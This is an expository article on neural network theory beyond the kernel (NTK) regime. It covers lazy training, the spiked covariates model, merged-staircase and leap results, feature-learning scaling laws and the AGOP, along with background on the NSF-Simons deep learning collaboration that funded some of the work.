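# Feature learning beyond the kernel regime: work from the NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning

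## Fixed kernels, learned features and the collaboration that studied them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. A kernel method is an older, simpler predictor that outputs a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. Its similarity function, the kernel, does not depend on the data. Around 2018, theorists found that very wide networks with suitably scaled weights behave almost exactly like kernel methods. This raised the question of whether a trained network does more than a kernel method with a well-chosen kernel.

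Feature learning is the main candidate for what neural networks do beyond kernel methods. It means that training changes which directions or patterns in the input a model responds to. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* (2024) gives the example of a network that decides whether the person in a photograph wears glasses. As it trains, the network learns to rely on the upper part of the face and ignore the hair and the lower part. A kernel method keeps comparing whole images in the way its designer chose at the start.

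Early experiments did not settle whether this difference matters. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues cite eight studies in which suitable kernels replaced networks with little loss of accuracy, and two that found a larger gap for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Kernel ridge regression

The standard kernel method in this literature is kernel ridge regression. Take $n$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a kernel $h(x,x')$ that measures how alike two inputs are. The predictor has the form

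$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,h(x,x_i),$$

so each training point contributes according to its similarity to $x$ and its own weight $a_i$. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,h(x_i,x_j).$$

The sum of squares is the error on the training data. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes complicated functions, and the kernel determines what counts as complicated. The solution can be computed directly by filling an $n\times n$ table $H$ with the similarities between training points, adding $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry, and solving a single linear system, which gives $a=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the predictor passes through every training label, provided $H$ is invertible.

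The labels affect only the weights $a_i$. This is a handicap when only a few aspects of the input matter. Ghorbani and colleagues study kernels that depend on two inputs only through their inner product, so rotating the whole dataset leaves every similarity unchanged. Such a kernel treats all input directions equally, even if the label depends on only three out of a thousand.

### A wide network to first order

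The link to networks comes from a Taylor expansion. The simplest network has one layer of $N$ hidden units:

$$f(x;b,W)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle).$$

Unit $i$ takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector $w_i$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, and contributes to the output with weight $b_i$. Now move every output weight from $b_i$ to $b_i+\varepsilon a_i$ and every input weight vector from $w_i$ to $w_i+\varepsilon s_i$, for a small $\varepsilon$. The output changes by

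$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\;+\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,\langle s_i,x\rangle\,\sigma'(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\;+\;O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The trained quantities, $a_i$ and $s_i$, enter linearly, and everything they multiply depends on the input and the random initial weights. So as long as the weights stay close enough to their initial values for the $\varepsilon^2$ terms to be negligible, the network is a linear model on fixed, random features.

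The sum containing $a_i$ is the *random features* model. It amounts to freezing the hidden layer at its random values and training only the output weights, so it has $N$ parameters. The sum containing $s_i$ is the *neural tangent* model, which has $Nd$ parameters for inputs of dimension $d$. Each corresponds to a kernel in the limit of infinite width, where averages over the distribution $\nu$ of the initial weights replace sums over units:

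$$h_{\mathrm{RF}}(x_1,x_2)=\int\sigma(\langle w,x_1\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w,x_2\rangle)\,\nu(dw),$$

$$h_{\mathrm{NT}}(x_1,x_2)=\langle x_1,x_2\rangle\int\sigma'(\langle w,x_1\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle w,x_2\rangle)\,\nu(dw).$$

When both layers are trained, the network's kernel is the sum of the two layers' kernels, up to the relative scaling of the layers. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced this kernel in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Ghorbani and colleagues use the name for the hidden-layer part alone, as is usual when the output weights are frozen.

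The attraction for theorists was that training became a solvable problem. Fitting a network is in general non-convex, and nothing guarantees that gradient steps reach a good solution. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in the survey *Deep learning*, set out what changes in the linear case. They consider gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the squared error. Let $r$ be the vector of training residuals, each a label minus the current prediction. For the linearized network,

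$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\frac{1}{n}K r,$$

where $K$ is the $n\times n$ table of tangent-kernel similarities between training inputs at initialization. Since $K$ never changes, the solution is elementary. The residual decays exponentially along each eigenvector of $K$, quickly where the eigenvalue is large and slowly where it is small. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero, and among all the weight settings that fit the data exactly, gradient flow ends at the one nearest to the starting point. For a network whose initial output is zero, the resulting predictor is kernel ridge regression with the NTK in the limit $\lambda\to 0$.

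All of this concerns the linearized network. Bartlett and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the real one to follow it. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the $n$ predictions with respect to the weights, $\sigma_{\min}$ for its smallest singular value at initialization, and $\mathrm{Lip}(J)$ for the fastest rate at which $J$ can change as the weights move. The condition is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(J)\,\|y-f(\theta_0)\|<\tfrac14\sigma_{\min}^2,$$

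with $f(\theta_0)$ the vector of initial predictions. Roughly, gradient flow has to remove the initial error before the features have moved appreciably. Under this condition the training loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$ with $\lambda_0=\sigma_{\min}^2/2n$, and the weights never travel further than $2\|y-f(\theta_0)\|/\sigma_{\min}$ from where they began.

The drawback is that the features are fixed at random initialization and do not depend on the labels. Adding layers to a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights does not make the NTK favour any direction of the input, because the kernel is rotationally invariant at every depth.

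### Width and the scale of initialization

Researchers call the setting in which a network follows its linearization the kernel regime, or lazy training. Whether a network is in this regime depends on both its width and the factor that scales the sum over its $N$ hidden units. If that factor is $1/\sqrt N$ and each unit's weights move by about $1/\sqrt N$, all in helpful directions, the output changes by roughly $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot N\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}=1$, enough to fit labels of ordinary size. The second-order terms add up to only about $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot N\cdot\tfrac1N=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}$, which vanishes as the network widens. If the factor is $1/N$ instead, each unit has to move by a distance of order one to change the output by the same amount. The second-order terms then do not vanish, and the features change however wide the network is. Theorists call this alternative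 the mean-field limit.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that scale is the more basic of the two causes. For the squared error they measure laziness by

$$\kappa=\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2},$$

the initial error times the curvature of the model, divided by the square of its slope. A value far below one is sufficient for lazy training, though not necessary. Multiplying the model's output by a constant $\alpha$ makes $\kappa$ fall as $1/\alpha$, so long as the initial output stays bounded. Essentially any smooth parametric model, wide or narrow, can thus become lazy if its output starts near zero. Larger initial weights have a similar effect: in a network with $q$ homogeneous layers, multiplying all initial weights by $c$ multiplies the output scale by $c^q$. Width enters because random contributions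 from many units cancel at initialization, which keeps the starting output small relative to the scale of the model.

Bartlett and colleagues quantify the trade-off for a two-layer network with $N$ hidden units and output factor $\alpha/\sqrt N$, trained on $n$ random Gaussian inputs of dimension $d$. With $\alpha$ of order one, their guarantee of lazy training requires $Nd$ to be much larger than $n^2$. If $\alpha$ is very large and the initial units come in pairs that cancel exactly, $Nd$ only has to be much larger than $n\log n$. For 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, ignoring constants and the Gaussian assumption, the threshold is about 4.6 million hidden units in the first case and about 840 in the second. These conditions are sufficient, and the true thresholds may be lower. But rescaling alone can make a modest network lazy, so "wide networks are kernel methods" is too loose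 a summary of the theory.

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training is desirable. They trained two-layer networks on data generated by a three-neuron network. With small initial weights, the trained units lined up with the directions of those three neurons. With large ones, the network fitted the data just as well while its weights barely moved. In 100 dimensions, its error on new data rose with the size of the initial weights until it matched that of the linearized model. Convolutional networks for image recognition also lost accuracy as they moved into the lazy regime, and ended up no more accurate than some classical linear methods. This is good evidence that the linearization omits something useful for vision, though not of what that something is.

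*Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) says that most of the literature treats width as the controlling quantity, with Chizat and colleagues as the exception. It credits Woodworth and colleagues with showing how initialization scale moves a matrix factorization model between a "kernel" and a "rich" regime. In a residual network, each of $L$ layers adds a correction to its input, scaled by a factor. According to *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026), Chizat has proved for independently initialized layers that a factor between $1/L$ and $1/\sqrt L$ makes each layer's weight movement vanish as depth grows, leaving each layer linear in its weights.

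A network can also change regimes during training. At a September 2025 meeting, Rong Ge of Duke University presented a sparse linear model with more parameters than data. Its training begins with feature learning, then enters an NTK phase that memorizes the noise (Simons Foundation, *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*). The model fits its noisy data perfectly but still needs close to the minimum number of samples.

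### The collaboration

That meeting was part of a research programme of the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science. In January 2020, NSF published a one-time call for two five-year projects on the foundations of deep learning (NSF, 2020). It offered $20 million in total, about half from each funder. NSF later announced $10 million for each winning team.

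One award, number DMS-2031883, went to the University of California, Berkeley, for the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, with Peter Bartlett as director. Grantome, a third-party grants database, gives its term as 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025. (The $2 million in Grantome's entry is an amount for fiscal year 2020, not the total.) The official list on the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* page has eleven members:

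| Institution | Members |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Peter Bartlett, Bin Yu |
| MIT | Alexander Rakhlin, Elchanan Mossel, Nike Sun |
| Stanford | Andrea Montanari |
| UC San Diego | Mikhail Belkin |
| UC Irvine | Roman Vershynin |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Nathan Srebro |
| EPFL, Lausanne | Emmanuel Abbé |
| Hebrew University | Amit Daniely |

The team built its agenda on three hypotheses. The first was that overparametrization, having more weights than the data require, makes optimization efficient. The second was that networks that fit their training data exactly can still predict well because of implicit regularization, the training algorithm's tendency to find certain solutions over others. The third was that depth gives richer representations by composing simple functions. In all three areas, practice was ahead of statistical theory. In a Berkeley press release reprinted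 in BigDATAwire as *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020), Bartlett said that much of the successful work "contradicts a lot of our classical understanding of statistical methodology".

The 2021 survey, whose three authors all belong to the collaboration, reports that optimization lacked a satisfactory theory outside the linear regime. It also finds that in the cases where fitting noisy labels exactly does no harm, the fitted function splits into a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that absorbs the noise but stays small on typical new inputs. In linear regression with well-behaved random inputs, this requires the data to vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. None of the results it reviews supports the idea that depth helps optimization or generalization. None of the three hypotheses names feature learning, and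 the theory was best developed for the linear regime, which excludes it.

The other award under the same call, DMS-2031985, funded THEORINET, a collaboration at Johns Hopkins University led by René Vidal, who has since moved to the University of Pennsylvania. Its aims include robustness, interpretability and the design of new architectures. The two collaborations are easy to confuse because they hold joint annual meetings and both have members at Berkeley and Stanford. Ge belongs to THEORINET. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, which Surya Ganguli of Stanford organizes, is separate from both.

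The Berkeley award's listed term ended a few weeks before the September 2025 meeting, which covered the collaborations' fifth year. An events calendar that the Simons Foundation published in early 2026 lists no further meeting of the two collaborations that year, but it would not necessarily show an extension to spend remaining funds.

The collaboration deserves more credit for one of the two works at the centre of this subject than for the other. Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Andrea Montanari posted their paper on networks and kernels in June 2020, before the award began, so it is not a product of the award. Montanari, a founding member, is the only one of the four on the collaboration's membership list. The paper's acknowledgements name four other NSF grants and one from the Office of Naval Research, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not change that list when they revised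 the paper in November 2021.

In a paper published in *Science* in March 2024, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin proposed that the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix showing which input directions most affect a model's output, describes the features that networks learn. UC San Diego lists NSF and Simons Foundation support for the collaboration among the paper's funding sources. Belkin, the corresponding author, presented work on Recursive Feature Machines at the joint meeting that September, according to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* page. These machines use the AGOP to let a kernel method learn features.

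## Theorems on when networks outperform kernels

By 2020, experiments in which kernels nearly matched networks seemed to conflict with theory. Kernels provably fail to learn even a single neuron, $f_*(x)=\sigma(\langle w_*,x\rangle)$. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a network with one hidden neuron learns this function from about $d\log d$ samples in $d$ dimensions. The corresponding kernel method's error does not vanish as $d$ grows, even if the number of samples grows as any fixed power of $d$.

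They propose that kernels do well when the inputs vary most in the directions that determine the label. Images may have this property, but the inputs in the single-neuron example vary equally in all directions.

### The spiked covariates model

Ghorbani and colleagues made the idea precise with what they call the spiked covariates model ("covariates" is the statistician's word for inputs). The target is a multi-index function, meaning that it depends on the $d$ inputs only through a few linear combinations of them:

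$$f_*(x)=\varphi(U^\top x).$$

Here $U$ is a $d\times d_0$ matrix with orthonormal columns, and $d_0$ is much smaller than $d$. The columns span the central subspace, which contains every direction that affects the label. Each input is the sum of a signal part inside this subspace and a noise part outside it. Both parts are uniformly distributed on spheres, with radii such that each signal coordinate has variance $r^2\ge 1$ and each noise coordinate has variance 1. The learner is given only $x$ and a noisy label, not $U$.

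Theorem 1 gives the test error of kernel ridge regression in terms of an effective dimension,

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\max(d_0,\;d/r^2).$$

Let $P_{>\ell}f_*$ be what remains of the target after subtracting its best approximation by a polynomial of degree $\ell$. If the number of samples $n$ is well above $d_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ and well below $d_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\,\ell+1}$, then

$$\text{test error}=\|P_{>\ell}f_*\|^2+\text{a term that vanishes as } d\to\infty.$$

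So the kernel learns only the part of the target up to degree $\ell$. A single neuron is generally not a polynomial, so some error remains when the sample size is any fixed power of $d$. The theorem holds for smooth inner-product kernels that satisfy a mild positivity condition, with any bounded amount of regularization. These kernels include the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth, so adding layers does not change the exponent.

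The formula for $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ has a simple explanation, which Misiakiewicz gave in a 2022 talk on the work of Ghorbani and colleagues. A kernel method in effect uses features $\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with random $w$, and such a feature helps only if $\langle w,x\rangle$ is correlated with the signal. For a typical random $w$, the share of the variance of $\langle w,x\rangle$ that comes from one signal coordinate is about

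$$\frac{r^2}{r^2d_0+d-d_0},$$

which equals $1/d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ to within a factor of about two. When $r^2$ is large, almost every random feature picks up the signal without any training. When $r^2$ is near 1, almost none does.

Take $d=1024$, $d_0=16$ and a quadratic target, so that $\ell=2$:

| Variance ratio $r^2$ | Share of input variance in the signal directions | $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ | Sample scale $d_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ |
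|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,024 | about 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 11% | 128 | about 16,000 |
| 64 | 50% | 16 | 256 |

These are scales, not exact requirements, because the theorem is asymptotic and omits constants. At $r^2=8$ the signal directions hold only about a ninth of the total variance, but the kernel's sample scale is already 64 times smaller than in the isotropic case. At $r^2=64$ the kernel does about as well as if it were given only the 16 relevant coordinates, and increasing the ratio further brings no more benefit. A general quadratic in 16 variables has 153 coefficients, so the number of samples needed could not fall much further.

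### Finite width, and what a network could represent

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, the same effective dimension determines how many hidden units $N$ a finite network needs in the kernel regime. The random features model captures the degree-$\ell$ part of the target once $N$ is well above $d_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\,\ell}$. The neural tangent model needs only $N$ well above $d_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\,\ell-1}$, because each unit has $d$ trainable parameters instead of one.

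The neural tangent model uses its parameters less efficiently than random features, though, because only about $Nd_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of its $Nd$ parameters help. For the quadratic target at $r^2=8$, random features need on the order of 16,000 units, with one parameter each. The neural tangent model needs only about 128 units, but they have 131,000 parameters in total.

A network whose hidden weights can be optimized does not depend on $r^2$ in this way. Theorem 4 bounds the error of the best such network by $\|P_{>\ell+1}f_*\|^2$, up to a vanishing factor, once $N$ is well above $d_0^{\,\ell}$. The proof uses pairs of units with weights $w+\varepsilon a$ and $w$, and output weights $1/\varepsilon$ and $-1/\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, each pair produces approximately $\langle a,x\rangle\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)$, which is one unit of the neural tangent model. So $N$ ordinary units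 can approximate $N/2$ neural tangent units whose weights $w$ all lie in the signal subspace, which has only $d_0$ dimensions. In the example, the scale for a quadratic is 16 units at every value of $r^2$.

Theorem 4 is a weaker statement about networks than Theorem 1 is about kernels. Theorem 1 applies to a predictor computed from a finite sample, but Theorem 4 involves neither data nor training. It concerns only the best possible weights, which gradient descent might never find.

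NeurIPS referees raised related doubts about the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues. One observed that the network bound follows directly from the kernel analysis and may be loose, in which case networks could do much better than it suggests. Another asked whether a linear projection followed by a nonlinear function favours networks, because a neuron has the same form.

Experiments on synthetic data match the kernel theory more closely than the network theory. Ghorbani and colleagues used $d=1024$, $d_0=16$ and a target of degree four. Kernel ridge regression with the NTK had substantially larger errors than a trained network of 4,096 hidden units. The kernel's error curves for different values of $r^2$ nearly coincided when plotted against $\log n/\log d_{\mathrm{eff}}$, as Theorem 1 predicts. But the trained network's error also rose as $r^2$ fell, although the best achievable error does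 not depend on $r^2$. Ghorbani and colleagues judged that it rose more slowly than the kernel's and left the effect for further study, while one referee thought the same plot showed it rising faster. In either case, training does not automatically find the weights that Theorem 4 proves exist.

### Staircases: what gradient training finds

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, took up the question of training, with support from the collaboration. They considered inputs made of $d$ independent fair coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$, and targets that depend on a small, fixed number of unknown coordinates. Two examples show the main result:

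$$f_1=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,\qquad f_2=x_1x_2x_3.$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ depend on the same three coordinates and both have degree three. Any linear method (a kernel or other fixed set of features) needs on the order of $d^3$ samples to learn either function if it must work for every choice of the three coordinates. A two-layer network in the mean-field regime, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses each sample once, learns $f_1$ from on the order of $d$ samples but cannot learn $f_2$ from that many.

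The difference comes from the order in which the weights can start to move. Let $u_i$ be a hidden unit's weight on coordinate $i$. In the limit of large $d$, the weights on the relevant coordinates start at zero. Early in training, while the network's output is still small, $u_i$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_*(x)\,x_i\,\sigma'(u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3)\bigr].$$

For $f_1$, the term $x_1$ makes $u_1$ grow at once. Once $u_1$ is nonzero, the term $x_1x_2$ moves $u_2$ at a rate of about $\sigma''(0)\,u_1$. Once both are nonzero, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ moves $u_3$ at a rate of about $\sigma'''(0)\,u_1u_2$. The three weights therefore grow roughly as $t$, $t^2$ and $t^4$. For $f_2$, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so all three stay at their initial value of zero.

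Abbe and colleagues call the general condition the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its monomials can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has it, but $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3x_4$ adds two new variables in any order.

They proved that the property is necessary for learning with order $d$ samples in this setting. Without it, the error stays above a positive constant for every learning-rate schedule and amount of regularization they allow. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. One exception is $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$, which is unchanged by swapping coordinates 1 and 2 along with 3 and 4. Training therefore keeps the corresponding weights equal, and the network cannot distinguish $x_1x_3$ from $x_2x_3$.

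This is a much stronger result about networks than Theorem 4, since it covers all of training on a finite sample. But the sufficiency proof is for networks whose hidden layer is trained before the output layer, and for general merged staircases it uses a special polynomial activation function. The guaranteed sample size is linear in $d$, but the constant in the proof grows doubly exponentially with the number of relevant coordinates.

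### Leap complexity

The 2022 result leaves open how long a network needs to learn functions such as $x_1x_2x_3$. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposed an answer based on a quantity called the leap. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any monomial adds when the monomials are ordered to make that number as small as possible. (For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the monomials, and a variable that enters with degree $k$ counts $k$ times.) Merged staircases have leap 1, and $x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 3.

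Their conjecture is that SGD with a fresh sample at each step needs about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors and apart from exceptional coefficients. Since each step uses one sample, this is also the sample requirement. For three functions of degree six, it compares with kernels as follows:

| Target | Leap | Samples, kernel methods | Samples, one-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
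| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | at least order $d^6$ | about $d^5$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | at least order $d^6$ | about $d^2$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 1 | at least order $d^6$ | order $d$ |

How hard a target is to learn depends on its degree for kernels and on its largest leap for networks. Low dimension alone therefore gives networks only a modest advantage, which is a single factor of $d$ on a pure product of $k\ge2$ variables. The advantage is large when simpler terms in the target let the network find the relevant variables a few at a time. This qualifies the picture from the spiked covariates model, in which the number of signal directions alone determines how large a network has to be.

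The exponent reflects how weak the initial signal is. Hidden weights start with magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$. If a unit has to learn $k$ variables together, its gradient has a correlation of only about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ with the relevant coordinates, and SGD needs about $d^{k-1}$ steps to amplify this signal. The loss hardly moves during that time, then falls quickly as the network fits the new term, and the next plateau begins.

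In one simulation with $d=100$ and 300 hidden units, the target was a sum of four products over nested sets of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the products in that order, with waiting times consistent with the leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

Abbe and colleagues proved only part of the conjecture. Their theorems concern two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time, with an added step that stops the hidden weights from growing too large. For nested products with leaps of at least two, they show that the hidden weights align with the relevant coordinates in about $d^{\mathrm{Leap}-1}$ steps. For a narrower class of functions, they also prove that the network then fits the target.

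The matching lower bounds apply to algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages of the label multiplied by a function of the input. Ordinary SGD uses individual samples, so these bounds do not strictly apply to it. The sample count also assumes that no sample is used twice. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training with several passes over the same data needs fewer samples, about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}/2,\,1)}$.

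Their experiments with standard SGD on five-layer networks show the same plateaus, so the technical modifications are probably not what produces them.

### Experiments on images

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the spiked covariates model on real images by changing how much the variance and the label information overlap. Most of the variance in natural images is in low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark, and the labels also depend mainly on these frequencies. In the model's terms, low frequencies are the signal directions and $r^2$ is large.

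The first experiment used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, each with 784 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to the high frequencies of both the training and the test images. The noise leaves the informative low frequencies unchanged but makes the inputs more isotropic, which should raise the effective dimension.

They compared a two-layer network of 4,096 hidden units with a neural tangent model of the same width and a random features model with 321,126 units, chosen to match the number of parameters. They also fitted the two infinite-width kernels and simple linear and quadratic models. On the original images, all the models except the linear one had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernels and their finite-width versions lost accuracy rapidly. The network also lost some accuracy but ended well ahead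 of them.

The second experiment removed label information from the high-variance directions. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced a growing share of the lowest frequencies with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance as the original data, so a classifier had to rely on the weaker high frequencies. They compared two- and three-layer networks with the matching NTKs on Fashion-MNIST, and a lightweight convolutional network with its own NTK on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the kernels initially performed close to the networks but fell behind quickly as the share of replaced frequencies grew.

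The experiments changed the images directly, in two different ways, rather than relying on correlations. They are therefore good evidence that kernels do well on these datasets partly because label information lies in high-variance directions. They are weaker evidence about why networks outperform kernels on natural images, where that alignment is intact and the gaps in these experiments were small. The perturbed images are artificial, and a frequency cut-off is a crude measure of image structure. Ghorbani and colleagues say that a nonlinear description, such as sparsity in wavelets, would be better. The experiments also measured only accuracy, so they do not show that the networks' weights had become aligned with the informative frequencies.

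Besides variance, built-in structure can help a fixed kernel. Misiakiewicz's talk lists a data-independent kernel that reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2020, up from 77% for a convolutional NTK in 2019, while convolutional networks exceed 99%. Kernels of this type compare small patches of an image and can pool the results across positions. Suppose a target of degree $\ell$ depends only on patches of $q$ neighbouring inputs and does not change when the whole input shifts. An ordinary inner-product kernel needs about $d^\ell$ samples, a patch-based kernel about $dq^{\ell-1}$, and one that also pools over all positions about $q^{\ell-1}$. These kernels do not learn features, because the designer supplies the structure in advance. A small gap between a network and a kernel can therefore mean that the kernel already contains the right features.

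### Feature learning and scaling laws

The results so far concern how the number of samples needed grows with the input dimension. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) instead study a network's scaling law, the power law by which its error falls with more training or a larger model. They built a solvable model in which whether feature learning changes this law depends on how hard the target is for the network's initial kernel.

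Bordelon and colleagues expand the target in the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK, whose eigenvalues fall as $k^{-\alpha}$. The part of the target beyond the first $k$ eigenfunctions has size $k^{-\alpha\beta}$, where the exponent $\beta$ describes the target's difficulty. They call the target easy if $\beta>1$, when its norm in the kernel's function space is finite, and hard if $\beta<1$, when that norm is infinite. Measurements on real datasets suggest that hard targets are typical.

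The model is a two-layer linear network on top of these eigenfunctions. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast its features change, and $\gamma=0$ gives the kernel regime. With unlimited width and data, the loss after training time $t$ falls as

$$t^{-\beta}\ \text{in the kernel regime},\qquad t^{-\chi}\ \text{with}\ \chi=\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}\ \text{for hard targets with feature learning}.$$

At $\beta=0.5$ the exponent rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and for very hard targets it nearly doubles. This increase comes from feedback between the features and the kernel. On a hard target, the kernel keeps growing during training, in proportion to $t^{1-\chi}$, so the network learns as if the elapsed time were $t^{2-\chi}$ instead of $t$. Substituting this effective time into the kernel-regime law gives $\chi=\beta(2-\chi)$, whose solution is the exponent above. On an easy target the kernel stabilizes,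 and feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

The error that remains after unlimited training falls with model size at the same rate in the kernel and feature-learning regimes. Feature learning still improves the compute-optimal exponent on hard targets, because it makes error fall faster with training time, and compute depends on both training time and model size.

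Bordelon and colleagues checked the predictions on ordinary nonlinear networks. Four-layer networks fitting functions on a circle followed the predicted exponents closely for both easy and hard targets. So did networks trained on a million generated images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, convolutional networks improved as predicted at first, and then faster than predicted.

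These tests support the model's account of when feature learning helps, but the model appears to underestimate how much it helps on at least one realistic task. One likely reason is that the model can only recombine its initial features, whereas a real network can form new ones. The model also assumes squared loss and plain SGD, while most modern systems use cross-entropy loss and adaptive optimizers.

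### From feature learning into the kernel regime

Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Leads to Benign Overfitting for Sparse Linear Regression*, worked out how a single training run can pass from one regime to the other. Their model fits the description of the one that Ge presented at the Simons Foundation meeting in 2025. The label is a noisy linear function of $d$ inputs, only $s$ of which matter, and there are far fewer samples than inputs. The learner writes its coefficient vector as

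$$\beta=v+\lambda(w^2-u^2),$$

with the squares taken entry by entry, and runs gradient descent on $v$, $w$ and $u$ together. (Here $\beta$ is a vector of coefficients, not the difficulty exponent above.)

The vector $v$ starts at zero, and $w$ and $u$ start at the same tiny value. The gradient for each entry of $w$ or $u$ is proportional to the entry itself, so entries that help explain the labels grow exponentially. The gradient for $v$ has no such factor, so $v$ grows only linearly.

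When $\lambda$ is large enough, training has two stages. In the first, the squared terms find the few relevant inputs while $v$ stays small. The second stage is much longer and behaves like the kernel regime: the squared terms barely change, and $v$ fits the remaining noise. Fitting this noise does little harm because $v$ spreads it over a great many coordinates.

The final model fits every noisy label, and its distance from the true coefficients is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{s\log^5(d)/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. This is within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate. The two standard ways to fit the data exactly are to pick the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients or the one with the smallest sum of their absolute values, and neither comes close to this rate.

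For Gaussian inputs, the guarantee requires $n$ to lie between roughly $s^4$ and $\sqrt d$. Feature learning here means only selecting coordinates, since the predictor is linear in its inputs throughout. The order of the stages also depends on choosing $\lambda$ well, and the proof uses a value that depends on the noise level, which a practitioner would have to estimate.

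## Measurements of what trained networks learn

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin use two matrices to identify which input directions a trained network uses, one derived from a layer's weights and the other from the function that the whole network computes. Feature learning has to be measured directly in this way because accuracy alone does not show whether the weights have come to favour the directions that determine the label.

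### The neural feature matrix and the AGOP

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Its neural feature matrix is $W^\top W$. For a direction $z$ of length one,

$$z^\top W^\top W z=\|Wz\|^2,$$

so the matrix records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. If the inputs are pixels, a large diagonal entry marks a pixel that the layer amplifies.

The AGOP of a model $f$ on $n$ data points is

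$$\mathrm{AGOP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

Here $z^\top\mathrm{AGOP}\,z$ is the average squared slope of $f$ in the direction $z$. If $f$ is a multi-index function, its gradient lies in the central subspace, so the AGOP is zero in every direction orthogonal to that subspace. For a deeper layer, the gradient is taken with respect to that layer's input, and for a model with several outputs, the AGOP sums the outer products of each output's gradient. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that statisticians had long used estimated gradients to find the relevant directions of multi-index models.

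Their proposal, now known as the Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA), is that in a trained network

$$W^\top W\propto(\mathrm{AGOP})^{s}.$$

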